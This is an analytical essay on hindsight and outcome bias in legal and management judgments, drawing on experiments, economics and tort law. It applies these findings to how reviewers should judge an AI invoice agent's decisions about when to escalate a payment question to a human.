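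Kamin and Rachlinski cite experiments in which neither rewards for accuracy nor appeals to try harder worked against hindsight bias. Rewards should help if people exaggerate their foresight mainly to flatter themselves. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also thought the main cause was probably how people process information rather than what they want to believe.

Roese and Vohs still give motives a role, particularly in people's belief that they would have foreseen the event. They distinguish this belief from misremembering an earlier forecast and from thinking that the event was inevitable, although they call the evidence for separating the three sparse. Thinking that the event was inevitable can bias a juror's judgment of whether a fact was material, even if the juror doesn't believe they would have foreseen the event.

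### Judges, negligence and police searches

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges, who handle much of the pretrial work in U.S. federal courts. The experiments covered five common errors of judgment, including hindsight bias, and all five significantly affected the judges' decisions. The judges seemed somewhat less prone than other people to two of the errors, but not to hindsight bias.

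Judges' decisions about negligence are closer to the question in the Duluth experiment. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarizes a 2016 article by Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan, which found that hindsight biased these decisions too. Legal training and experience therefore do not reliably protect judges from hindsight bias when they decide what somebody should have foreseen.

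Hindsight bias in judges can affect people who never go to court. Bigus and Georgiou (2025) cite evidence that judges assessing auditors' work overestimate how likely it is that an auditor took too little care. Their mathematical analysis suggests that auditors who expect this will do too much checking. An employee whose manager judges by hindsight has a similar reason to escalate too many decisions.

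Police searches seem to be an exception. Under American law, officers generally need *probable cause*, meaning reasonable grounds to expect that a search will find evidence of a crime. What they find cannot supply those grounds afterwards. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich found that knowing the outcome of a search had little effect on judges' rulings on probable cause.

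The subject matter alone does not explain this, because the results of searches do affect laypeople's judgments. Kamin and Rachlinski describe a study in which Jonathan Casper and colleagues presented a lawsuit against police officers to students and to adults called for jury service. Both groups were more sympathetic to the man suing when the search had found nothing than when it had found damning evidence against him. Some of this may be outcome bias, since people feel sorrier for someone who had nothing to hide. But Dorothy Kagehiro and colleagues found that the result of a search also strongly influenced students' views of whether it had been legal.

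General legal training cannot be the explanation either, since the judges in the other studies had it too. Training in this area of law is a more likely explanation. Courts have ruled on thousands of searches, so a judge can often compare the officer's reasons with those in earlier cases instead of estimating a probability from scratch. Medical custom gives jurors a similar standard in malpractice cases. If comparison with earlier cases prevents the bias, the bias should return when a search resembles none of them. Experimenters could test this by varying how closely the facts match a precedent.

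Practice may also help. Many judges approve search warrants, so they regularly assess an officer's reasons before anyone knows what the search will find. This is plausible because Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found that familiarity with a task changes the size of the bias. The effects of precedent and practice are hard to separate, because judges learn precedent and get practice through the same work.

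Judges may be alert to hindsight bias because they often have to exclude damning evidence that the police found illegally. This explanation is weaker, because warnings about the bias have had little effect elsewhere. A judge who knows to disregard drugs found in a car still has to work out how suspicious the car looked before the officer opened it.

Knowing the outcome can also change a judge's estimate without changing her ruling. Suppose a judge treats a 40% chance of finding evidence as enough to justify a search. If knowing the outcome raises her estimate from 60% to 70%, she upholds the search either way. If it raises her estimate from 35% to 45%, she upholds a search she would otherwise have rejected. An experiment that uses only clear cases can therefore make judges look more resistant to hindsight bias than they are. Researchers can check for this by asking for probabilities as well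 as rulings and by including borderline cases.

### From negligence to materiality

None of these experimenters asked people whether a fact was important enough to disclose. *Hindsight bias and law*, a systematic review, covers medical malpractice, forensic investigation, negligence, patents and criminal law, but not securities disclosure. The case for expecting the bias in decisions about materiality therefore depends on how similar those decisions are to the tasks studied.

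The similarity is strongest when a fact matters because of something that may happen later. The test in *Basic* combines an event's probability and magnitude, as one side of Hand's formula does. A juror who overestimates the chance of a flood after learning that one happened will probably do the same with a merger.

But the Duluth students had to estimate only the probability, because the experimenters gave them the loss, the cost of prevention and the 10% threshold. Jurors in a securities case must also decide how much a merger would have mattered and how much is enough to be material, so hindsight can affect more parts of their decision. The total effect is not necessarily larger, though, because an explicit threshold may have encouraged some students to choose a probability that justified their verdict.

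The negligence experiments are a weaker guide to facts such as the two chairmanships in *TSC*, which already existed and did not depend on a future event. Fischhoff's relevance ratings are the nearest evidence for these, and they show that people can rank the same facts differently once they know the outcome, even when they try to ignore it. However, he asked how far each fact had determined the outcome, whereas the legal test is how much a fact would have mattered to somebody making a decision. A shareholder might care that National's president chaired TSC's board even if this had no effect on how the merger turned out.

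Most judges in the probable-cause studies may have been able to rely on precedent, but precedent offers less protection against hindsight bias in materiality cases. The Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to replace the flexible materiality standard with fixed rules. Earlier decisions still help when the facts are similar, but a judge or jury must usually weigh the particular facts again, which makes materiality closer to negligence than to the law of searches.

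Deciding whether to ask a principal resembles the decision about the bridge operator, with the cost of asking in place of the operator's wages. Suppose a telephone call about new bank details costs $50 in time and delay and would certainly prevent a $10,000 loss if the change were fraudulent. The *escalation threshold*, the probability of error above which asking costs less on average than acting without asking, is then 0.5%. If the real chance of fraud was 0.3%, paying without a call cost less on average. A reviewer whose hindsight doubles the odds will put the chance at about 0.6% and conclude that the agent should have called. If the real chance was 2%, the agent should have called, and the bias doesn't change the reviewer's conclusion.

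The doubling in this example comes from Fischhoff's average, which is not a reliable guide for events this rare. In his first experiment, students who did not know the ending gave the least likely outcome an average chance of 6.3%, and the Duluth experiment used a threshold of 10%. Fischhoff found that estimates for unlikely outcomes rose the most in relative terms, so the distortion could be greater for chances well below 1%. But people also find it hard to tell a 0.3% chance from a 0.6% chance even before the outcome is known, so a reviewer's error may owe as much to that difficulty as to hindsight.

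## Studies of credit and blame for luck

The students in the Duluth experiment could disagree about the risk of a flood because nobody had told them the probability. Studies of outcome bias usually state the probability, so that all participants judge the decision using the same odds.

### One operation with two endings

The best-known example comes from Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In it, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania graded the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They were told to judge "the quality of thinking that went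 into it". The average grade was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

Each student graded 15 medical cases, including both versions of this one, and many said they had remembered their earlier grade and repeated it. The two grades were equal in 46% of the matched pairs, the success got the higher grade in 44%, and the failure got the higher grade in 9%. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect the grade. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had graded the successes higher on average.

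Twenty students are too few to measure the effect precisely. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, dropped the design in which each person grades both versions and reached the conclusion in its title. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans about the heart operation as one of some 500 questions for *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset for testing whether language models can imitate individual people. Each participant read one version. The average grade was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations if the groups were of similar size. The gap fell from 0.78 points to 0.60 when the same people answered the same version again about a month later.

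Most participants did not condemn the physician whose patient died. On the rating scale, 1 means that the decision was correct but the opposite would have been reasonable too, and 2 means that it was correct, all things considered. The patient's death lowered the physician's rating by most of the one-point difference between those two grades.

But Toubia and colleagues did not give both groups the same risk. The stated chance of dying was 8% in the version where the operation succeeded and 2% in the version where the patient died. People therefore gave the better grade to the physician who took four times the risk for the same benefit. The man could expect ten more years without the operation. If a patient who survives it can expect fifteen, the operation offers an average of 13.8 years at the higher risk and 14.7 at the lower one, so both decisions were good bets.

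The gap is harder to interpret because the groups differed in risk as well as outcome. The lower risk should have raised the grade after the death, if it had any effect, so the 0.78 gap probably understates the outcome's effect. However, each participant saw only one of the risk figures and may have thought of it simply as small. The result therefore doesn't show that people would prefer the riskier physician if they compared the two side by side.

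### Inferring carelessness from a bad result

People who rate a decision lower after a bad result may be reasoning sensibly, because a reviewer often knows less than the person who decided, and the result can be evidence about the missing information. Baron and Hershey discuss an earlier study in which nurses read about a colleague who left a bed rail down, and whose patient then either fell out of bed or did not. A fall is some evidence that the patient was restless, which the colleague might have been able to see.

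The same reply applies to the heart operation. A death might suggest that this patient was frailer than most and that the physician should have noticed. The question in *Twin-2K-500* doesn't rule out that inference, so the large sample is better evidence of the gap's size than of its cause. Baron and Hershey's smaller experiments are more useful for identifying the cause because they ruled out these explanations in different ways.

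In one experiment by Baron and Hershey, 29 students read that the physician who made the decision never carried out the operation and could not choose who did. They were also told that the physician had no relevant information beyond what they had been given, and that there was nothing more to find out. Baron and Hershey discarded the grades of anyone who thought that outcomes ought to count, but the remaining students still graded the successes 2.9 points higher on a scale from −30 to 30. They also predicted the physician's future competence, supposedly to help patients choose a doctor, and gave the lucky physicians 3.4 points more out of 100. Both differences were small. An earlier experiment had found a gap of about 5 points on the −30 to 30 scale for physicians' surgical decisions. Some of that gap may have come from inferences about the surgeon, although different students took part.

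Another experiment replaced medicine with gambling, where there is no skill to infer. Forty students read about a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. A fair roulette wheel would decide the gamble, and he would learn the result whichever option he chose.

| His choice | Result of the gamble | Average grade (−30 to 30) |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
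| The $200 | He would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| The $200 | He would have won nothing | 15.1 |

The man who lost received an average grade 14 points lower than the man who won, even though he knew as much and neither could have known more.

The last experiment is the hardest to explain away, because in one version the person who lost had made a better decision than the person who won. Baron tested 111 students in his class on thinking and decision-making. They imagined that another student was drawing cards on behalf of both of them, and that each of them would get $20 for a red card and nothing for a black one. The other student could draw from an ordinary deck, half red and half black, or from a mystery deck of unknown composition. In the version where the loser had decided better, the student drew first from the mystery deck and then from the ordinary one, and either won both times or lost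 both times.

A student who has just drawn a red card from the mystery deck has a reason to stay with it. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the chance of another red card is now about two-thirds, compared with half for the ordinary deck. After a black card, the student is right to switch. Both students switched, so the loser's second choice was correct and the winner's was a mistake. Yet 13 of the 29 people who read about the winner became more willing to let that student decide for them again, and only one became less willing. Among the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

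Baron and Hershey concede that people may not believe what an experimenter tells them about the decision-maker's knowledge. This objection is fair for the experiment with physicians but much weaker for a roulette wheel. For the mystery deck, careful inference would have favoured the loser. Some people seem to treat luck as a personal quality. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions."

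A company that logs every message and file its invoice agent saw often has little good reason to use the result when reviewing the agent's decision, because the reviewer has little left to infer from the theft. If the log is incomplete, a bad result may fairly make the reviewer suspicious about the missing part.

### Credit for asking a useless question

The roulette experiment is also relevant to an agent that stops to ask. People graded the cautious choice, taking the $200, almost 6 points lower when the gamble would have paid off. An accounts manager is in a similar position to these raters when she phones a supplier and learns that the new bank details are genuine, because she then knows that the agent could safely have paid at once. Across all the gambles, missing a gain lowered the grade by about half as much as losing one did.

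A medical case in the same paper points the other way. A woman has a 5% chance of having a curable cancer that becomes more painful to treat if treatment is delayed. She and her physician agree to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also give a false positive in 20% of healthy patients. A positive result would raise her chance from 5% to only about 17%. The physician should skip the X-ray because it could not justify immediate treatment and has its own cost and danger.

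| Physician's decision | Average grade if she had no cancer | Average grade if she had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the X-ray, which was negative | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Skipped the X-ray | −1.0 | −9.3 |

The cancer lowered both grades, but the choice to test affected them far more. The 41 students gave a physician higher grades for gathering information that could not help, probably because few of them did the calculation. When Baron and Hershey repeated the case with other students, those students rated skipping the X-ray at about −11 whether or not the woman had cancer, and ordering it at 13 or more.

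An agent that asks needlessly may therefore get credit for looking careful. The students did not have to pay for the X-ray or undergo it, whereas an accounts manager loses part of her morning to an unnecessary question, which may explain why companies find such questions irritating. People who review escalations from a distance may judge them more generously than the people the agent interrupts.

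The same 41 students also rated how much weight each consideration deserved. They gave more weight to the arguments for surgery, relative to those against it, when a physician's decision to operate had turned out well than when the patient had died. Fischhoff found something similar with the facts of the Nepal war. This matters for materiality because an 8% risk seemed to deserve more attention after a patient had died from it. Baron and Hershey found no such shift when patients decided on their own surgery, or in the X-ray cases, but the outcome affected the grades there too, so a change in which arguments stand out can explain only part of outcome bias.

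### Managers saved by luck

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people treat a near miss more like a success or a failure. Students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a failed one, or a near miss that avoided failure partly by luck. They rated the near-miss manager about the same as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

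If the decisions were equally good, a consistent rater would have given all three managers the same mark. A rater looking for signs of carelessness should have marked down the near miss as well, because a mission that survives only by chance also reveals a weakness. Treating the near miss as a plain success fits a rater who looks mainly at whether the mission worked, but neither of the other two.

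Dillon and Tinsley then ran experiments on what people do after a near miss. In one, they gave two groups the same data about past failures, and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Across these experiments, people with near-miss information were more inclined to choose the riskier option.

People felt safer after near misses but did not necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Someone who doesn't know how dangerous a hazard is can reasonably learn a little from each time it does no harm, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that this did not account for the results. They speculate that the feeling comes from association and the estimate from applying rules. If they are right, an accounts manager can give a sensible figure for the risk of fraud and still have stopped worrying about it, so asking her for the figure would not reveal the problem.

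Near misses can also make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when they lead to complacency and when they lead to action, using examples such as hurricanes and an oil rig in the path of a storm. According to an article published by AIHA, an American association of occupational health specialists, these researchers distinguish between near misses that people see as *resilient*, meaning that good work prevented the accident, and those they see as *vulnerable*, meaning that only luck did. The article treats these mostly as two ways of seeing the same event, and says that people are much more likely to find near misses reassuring than alarming.

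The wording of a report may therefore matter. "The supplier confirmed receipt" and "we sent $10,000 to an account nobody had checked, and it was the supplier's" can describe the same payment, but a manager who reads only the first has little reason to think about luck.

### Decisions that nobody notices

After most decisions not to escalate, the agent goes ahead, nothing bad happens, and the principal never learns that there was a choice. Near-miss research is most relevant to these decisions because even careless ones nearly always end well.

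In the earlier example, a $50 telephone call would prevent a $10,000 loss. If 2% of e-mails about new bank details are fraudulent, which is above the 0.5% threshold, the agent should call every time. If it never calls, about 20 of every 1,000 payments will be fraudulent and the company will lose about $200,000, while 1,000 calls would have cost $50,000. A manager who grades by results will still approve the roughly 980 decisions that ended well, although every decision not to call was wrong.

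If the agent does call each time, the same manager will see 980 calls that turn out to be unnecessary. She feels the burden of each call when it happens, but she never experiences the 20 thefts that the calls prevent. Judging the agent by results therefore favours not calling in both cases.

A small company might not see any fraud for a long time. If 2% of such payments are fraudulent, the chance that 50 of them are all genuine is about 36%, even though the agent should have called about each one. The manager is therefore wrong to treat 50 genuine payments as strong evidence that the danger is smaller. She would be right to think so after a thousand in a row, since that would hardly ever happen at a 2% rate.

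Dillon and Tinsley's participants read an account in which luck had played a part, but managers seldom get such an account of a routine payment. Tinsley, Dillon and Madsen, in *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, distinguish dramatic escapes from the much more common small failures that cause no immediate harm and often go unremarked. If people treat a near miss as a success even when someone describes it to them, they are unlikely to do better when nobody has identified it. The experiments may therefore understate the problem for silent decisions.

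How often people report near misses also depends on the organisation. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (BYU News, 2014) describes business professor Peter Madsen's study of anomalies during two decades of unmanned NASA flights. Near misses were less likely to come to light when the agency's safety climate was poor. Reporting improved when NASA put safety ahead of other goals and stressed the importance of the project. Periods with a better climate may have differed in other ways, so the emphasis on safety may not have caused the extra reports. But a fall in reported near misses is still weak evidence that an organisation has become safer.

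### When the reviewer pays or delegates

Grading a fictional physician has no consequences for anyone, but principals also decide how much to pay an agent and whether to trust it with the next decision. They can lose money if they judge wrongly.

In *On the Failure of Hindsight-Biased Principals to Delegate Optimally*, Danz, Kübler and colleagues (2015) asked people online to predict results during the 2010 football World Cup. Once the results were known, the participants tried to recall their predictions, and the researchers used their answers to measure each person's hindsight bias. The same people also played a game in which they chose whether to delegate. Those the researchers classed as hindsight-biased failed to delegate optimally more often than the others, as the researchers' mathematical model had predicted.

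A principal who wrongly remembers having expected a result will think such results are easier to predict than they are. She may then give an expert too little credit for predicting one, or judge an expert who missed it too harshly. But the experimenters could not assign hindsight bias at random, so something else, such as inattention, may have made the same people worse at both tasks. The results therefore suggest, but do not show, that the bias harms principals as well as the agents they judge.

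In *Understanding Outcome Bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) tested more directly whether people punish bad luck. Principals in their experiment could see exactly how much effort an agent had made, so the result gave them no further information about effort. They still judged unlucky agents more harshly than lucky ones who had made the same effort. Independent third parties were just as biased, which suggests that a disappointed principal's anger is not the main cause. Principals who could choose whether to learn about the luck did not avoid the information that biased them. Both principals and third parties also tended to believe that lucky agents worked harder in general, inferring something about the agent's character from an event the agent did not control.

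Companies reward luck on a much larger scale. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) studied changes in company performance that chief executives could not have caused, such as those due to oil price movements. They found that pay rose about as much for a dollar of lucky profit as for a dollar of profit in general. Pay depended less on luck at companies with better governance.

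That last finding complicates the comparison with the laboratory studies. Directors may misjudge a lucky executive, as Baron and Hershey's students misjudged a lucky gambler. But an executive who controls the board can also use a good year as an excuse for a pay rise, and the board may allow it even though it knows the profit came from luck. Competition for executives could have the same effect. During an oil boom, rival companies can afford to offer an oil executive more, and the board may have to match them even if it gives the executive no credit for the price of oil.

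## When an outcome is evidence about a decision

Reviewers who ignore results to avoid outcome bias can miss evidence about the decision. A stolen payment, for example, can be evidence that an agent was careless, and a reviewer who ignores it may leave that agent in place. How much a result should count depends on what the agent should have done and what else the reviewer knows about the decision.

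### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the invoice agent now handles smaller payments. A telephone call to check new bank details costs the company $20 in time and delay, and a payment to the wrong account loses $2,000. Let *p* be the probability, given everything the agent can see, that the details are false. If the agent asks, the company spends $20 whatever the truth is. If it pays without asking, the company loses *p* × $2,000 on average. Asking is therefore cheaper when

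*p* × cost of an error > cost of asking

Dividing both sides by the cost of an error gives the escalation threshold:

*p* > cost of asking ÷ cost of an error

Here the threshold is $20 ÷ $2,000, or 1%. This is Judge Hand's negligence formula with a telephone call as the precaution.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for AI agents in terms of the chance of being right. Their agent escalates when that chance is below 1 minus the ratio of the two costs, which is 99% in this example. They prove that this threshold has the lowest expected cost if the agent's estimates are accurate, and that a constant error in the estimates raises the expected cost, with larger errors raising it more. If the invoice agent always overrated its chance of being right by half a percentage point, it would pay without asking until the true risk reached 1.5%. In practice, language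 models apply widely different thresholds.

The formula assumes that asking always prevents the error. If a call caught only 80% of frauds, it would save only 80% of the expected loss, and the threshold would rise to 1.25%.

### One payment and a thousand payments

The table compares three agents. One always asks before paying. The other two pay without asking, the careful one when the risk is 0.5% and the careless one when it is 5%.

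| Agent | Wrong payments per 1,000 | Expected cost per 1,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, pays at 0.5% risk | 5 | $10,000 |
| Careless, pays at 5% risk | 50 | $100,000 |
| Always asks | 0 | $20,000 |

The careful agent is right not to ask, and saves the company $10,000 compared with calling every time. Not asking is a mistake for the careless agent, whose payments cost the company $80,000 more than they would with calls. Yet 95% of the careless agent's payments end well, so a manager who looks at only one will probably see nothing wrong.

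Suppose the manager doesn't know which agent she has, thinks the two equally likely, and cannot see how much risk it took. She can compare how often each agent would produce the result. A wrong payment is ten times as likely from the careless agent, so one failure raises the probability that she has that agent from 50% to 91%. A successful payment is almost equally likely from either (95% for the careless agent and 99.5% for the other), so one success lowers the probability only from 50% to 49%. It takes about 50 successes to cancel one failure.

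The manager is therefore right to treat a failure as a warning, but a single success should reassure her very little. A long run of successes is more informative. After 100 correct payments in a row, the probability that she has the careless agent is about 1%.

The conclusion also depends on how common careless agents are. If only one in 20 is careless, a single failure raises the probability that an agent is careless from 5% to 34%, so the agent was probably unlucky. A manager who reviews only failures can easily get the starting probability wrong. If the two types are equally common, 91% of the failures she sees come from careless agents. She may come to think that 91% of all agents are careless, then count the next failure as fresh evidence and put the probability at 99%. She should start from the share of careless agents among all agents, including those she never reviewed because their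 payments went well.

Even a long record can mislead if the agents faced different conditions, because an agent assigned to suppliers whose e-mail has been hacked will lose more money than one that was not. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, accepts outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, such as that the decision-maker has proper incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities. He proposes testing instead whether an agent's choices respond consistently to probabilities and stakes. For example, if an agent asks about a 2% risk of losing $2,000 but not about a 2% risk of losing $20,000, a reviewer can find the fault without knowing what happened to either payment. However, an agent can pass this test and still be consistently wrong about the risk.

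### When the record makes the result redundant

A standard problem in economics is how to pay an agent whose effort the principal cannot see. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows when the principal should use information besides the financial result. Under Holmström's *informativeness principle*, an additional signal can improve the contract if and only if it adds information about what the agent did, beyond what the existing signals show. Even a very noisy signal has some value if it is free to collect and use.

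Call the existing signal *x*, the additional one *y* and the agent's action *a*. The additional signal is useless when the probability *f* of seeing the two signals together splits into two factors:

*f*(*x*, *y*; *a*) = *g*(*x*, *y*) × *h*(*x*; *a*)

Only *h* depends on the action, and *h* does not contain *y*, so once the principal knows *x*, learning *y* cannot change what she should believe about the action.

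For the invoice agent, let *x* be the true risk of the payment, *y* whether the money reached the supplier, and *a* whether the agent was careful or careless. If the log shows that the agent paid at a 5% risk, the manager knows that it should have asked. A successful payment doesn't make that decision any better, because 95 of every 100 payments at that risk succeed whichever agent makes them. If the log shows a 0.5% risk, the agent was right to pay, even if the money was stolen. The 91% figure applied only because the manager could not see the risk.

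Holmström asked when to add other information to the financial result. The same condition applies when a company has a good log and is deciding whether to add the result. Holmström also pointed out that a principal who could observe the agent's action could base the contract on it, so the agent would not bear extra risk from luck.

In practice, an AI agent's log is more likely to contain the agent's own estimate of the risk than the true figure. Suppose the agent wrote "0.5%" before a payment that went wrong, and the manager thinks its estimates are equally likely to be accurate or ten times too low. By the same arithmetic as before, the failure raises the probability that they are too low from 50% to 91%. So the result can be evidence that the agent misjudges risk, even if its choice was reasonable given its estimate. The remedy would be to improve its estimates rather than lower its threshold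 for asking.

The principle also shows which features of a bad result matter. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the example of burglary insurance. The customer's precautions affect whether a burglar gets in but not how much he takes, so the size of the loss gives no further evidence about the precautions. The best contract therefore has the customer pay a fixed amount after any burglary and the insurer cover the rest. Likewise, if a thief empties a supplier's account within the hour, that is no evidence that the invoice agent was more careless than if the bank had recovered half the transfer. The size of the invoice does matter, because the agent knew it beforehand and a larger invoice lowers the threshold for asking.

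A failure can stop being evidence of a bad decision once its cause is known. Holmström's 1979 article gives the example of a natural disaster that destroys a crop. The landowner should not hold the farm workers responsible for the loss. In another example, a repairman maintains a machine that can also break down because of a part he does not control. If the owner can find out which part failed, the best contract pays the repairman more when it was the part he does not control. Similarly, a company should find out whether a payment went astray because the bank details were false or because the bank made a mistake.

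Holmström also considered investigating only when the result is bad enough. This loses some information but saves money, and he thought the savings explained why the practice is so common. He thought checking at random was quite effective when the check is precise. Investigating only failures works fairly well for a principal who uses the findings to set pay, because an agent that might fail has a reason to be careful every time. It works less well for a company that wants to find its careless agents, since 95% of the careless agent's payments succeed.

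The same model explains why a company might reasonably penalize failures without thinking that anyone was careless. The penalty makes effort worthwhile for the agent. In the model, the principal already knows how hard the agent will work under the contract she offered, so she has no need to infer effort from the result, although Holmström noted that the best contract looks as if she is doing so. A penalty set in advance is therefore not a finding that this particular agent did badly.

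According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, economists generally regard the principle as the most robust result in this field, and researchers have used it to test whether chief executives' pay is efficient. Pay that rises with the oil price appears to fail the test. Holmström accepted that companies should often remove such luck from pay, but he did not think they should remove it completely in this case. Oil executives also decide how much to invest, and they may invest badly if their pay ignores the oil price. This argument is about future incentives, so it gives no reason to think better of a decision because the oil price later rose.

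### The driver who had no gun

Courts disagree about whether a jury should hear how a decision turned out. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, discusses *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), in which a police officer stopped a car whose passenger matched the description of a robber. The driver reached into his coat, and the officer shot and killed him. The officer said the driver moved quickly, as if going for a weapon, but other witnesses disputed this. The driver turned out to be unarmed.

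When the family sued, most of the Seventh Circuit's judges held that the jury should not learn this, because the officer had not known it when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. Most courts in later similar cases have followed the majority.

The informativeness principle supports the dissent on these facts. An unarmed man is less likely than an armed one to move as if he were drawing a gun, so the absence of a gun is some evidence against the officer's account. If a clear video had shown the movement, the jury would have known what the officer saw, and the search of the body would have added little. The majority's rule suits a case with a complete record, which this case lacked.

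*Hindsight Evidence* argues that an outcome is relevant whenever it is more likely if one side's account is true than if the other's is, and that courts should admit such evidence more often. It accepts that hindsight bias is real, and would still let judges exclude the evidence when its risk of misleading substantially outweighs its value. It also distinguishes judging a decision from judging a danger. If a toaster explodes, the explosion is evidence that the toaster was dangerous, whether or not the manufacturer could have known.

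*Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) argues that it is rational to use the outcome as evidence when the defendant was in a position to know the risk and now has a reason not to be open about it. An accident then suggests that the risk was higher than the defendant admits.

Keeping the outcome from jurors therefore prevents them from drawing fair inferences from it as well as exaggerated ones. *Hindsight Bias & Tort Liability* (1999) notes that Arkes and Schipani, who compared doctors with company directors, recommended splitting trials into stages, which would let a jury judge the conduct before it hears about the harm. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the other evidence shows about what the defendant knew.

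### Asking in order to avoid blame

Suppose reviewers know the 1% threshold but overestimate a payment's risk by a factor of five whenever it fails. When one of the careful agent's payments fails, they judge its risk to have been 2.5% instead of 0.5% and conclude that the agent should have asked. Only payments with a true risk of 0.2% or less are safe from blame, since five times 0.2% is 1%. An agent that wants above all to avoid blame will therefore ask whenever the risk is above 0.2%.

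If 1,000 payments each carry a 0.5% risk of theft, this agent makes 1,000 calls, and the company spends $20,000 to prevent expected losses of $10,000. Its reviewers will probably think the policy is working, because the thefts have stopped and nobody can tell which five payments would have been stolen.

An AI agent has no job to lose, but a developer who rewrites its instructions after every failure that reviewers call careless will also push it toward defensive asking. The 0.2% figure, like Bigus and Georgiou's result for auditors, comes from a calculation and does not show how common defensive asking is.

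If hindsight always inflated estimates fivefold, the company could correct for it by blaming an agent after a failure only when the reviewer's estimate exceeded 5%. But the experiments found that hindsight bias varies with the type of question and the outcome, so one correction would be too large for some cases and too small for others.

Whether an agent asks too often also depends on who pays for the questions. Suppose the agent is a contractor who pays $20 for each call and the full $2,000 for each failure that reviewers blame on him. At a 0.5% risk, he expects to lose $10 by making a payment without calling, so he still would not spend $20 on a call, even knowing that the reviewers are biased. He would ask too often only if being blamed hurt him more than losing the money, for example because he would lose the contract, or if somebody else paid for the calls. Employees usually don't pay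 for their questions, because the company does, but they still take the blame for failures.

### From negligence to strict liability

Under *strict liability*, people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care, whereas under negligence they pay only if they did not. *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (Rachlinski, 1998) argued that hindsight bias makes negligence work more like strict liability. Negligence protects careful people only if the court can recognize, after an accident, that the risk had looked small beforehand. If knowing about the accident makes the risk look large, the court will find some careful people negligent. If the bias were strong enough, everyone who caused an accident would have to pay, even though the law still required proof of carelessness.

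In the Duluth experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, hindsight bias seems to have swayed only some decisions, since a substantial minority of the students at the trial still excused the city. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* also attributes harsh verdicts to outcome bias, which leads people to assume that anyone who causes an accident has been careless.

Strict liability does not by itself make people too cautious. A company that bears every loss from its payments will still compare the $20 cost of asking with the expected loss of *p* × $2,000, and ask only when the risk is above 1%. At a 0.5% risk, about five payments in every 1,000 will go wrong, and the company will accept the loss of about $10,000 as a cost of doing business. Negligence judged with hindsight bias may therefore do less economic harm than it seems to, if the person held liable owes only the loss and also bears the cost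 of precautions.

Strict liability requires payment without implying that the person who pays behaved badly, while a finding of negligence does imply it. Such a finding can lose a professional clients, and a company that wrongly faults an AI agent may replace or retrain one that was working properly.

Some people who hold a careful defendant liable may be expressing a preference rather than making a mistake. *Must Torts Be Wrongs?* reports four studies by Sanders, Kugler and colleagues of how people assign responsibility for accidents between strangers. Depending on the situation, a substantial share of participants assigned liability to people who had not been negligent. Some jurors may think that whoever caused the harm should pay, and call the conduct negligent because the law offers no other way to reach that result. If so, correcting their estimates of the risk would not change their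 verdicts.

### When the principal is busy

The threshold formula treats the burden of asking as fixed, but the burden is greater when the person answering is busy. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that rely on the same person for answers. Each agent lacks a piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. It can search old records, ask the person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns penalties to searches, interruptions, answers and delays.

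Wang and colleagues compared several policies on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Always asking the person cost 6.3% more on average than the best possible policy when the person was always available, but 60.1% more when the person was available a quarter of the time. An agent that always asks its manager instead of searching for an answer itself does little harm if she has time to spare, but much more harm if other agents are waiting for her.

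The right choice can also depend on what those other agents need. In one example, an urgent question competes with a less urgent one whose agent is unlikely to find the answer itself. With only these two waiting, it is very slightly better for the person to answer the urgent question first. If a third question arrives that only the person can answer, the less urgent of the original two should go first, because the agent with the urgent question has a 75% chance of finding its own answer meanwhile, which would free the person for the third. A reviewer who looked only at the urgent task could not tell that making it wait was right.

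A reviewer also can't judge an agent by how often it asks. An agent with other work should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because it can do that work while it waits. Letting agents withdraw questions they have since answered themselves can reduce the total burden even as the number of questions rises.

Wang and colleagues then used language-model agents for purchasing tasks, with a scripted program in place of the person. When answers were scarce and searching was expensive, agents asked 3.0 questions per four tasks under the policy that took the queue into account, and 4.0 under a policy that planned for each agent separately. The queue-based policy cost 11.2% less on average, but this setting had only ten trials and the savings varied widely. The agents recognized every successful search, so the trials show the effect of coordination, not of better judgment by the agents.

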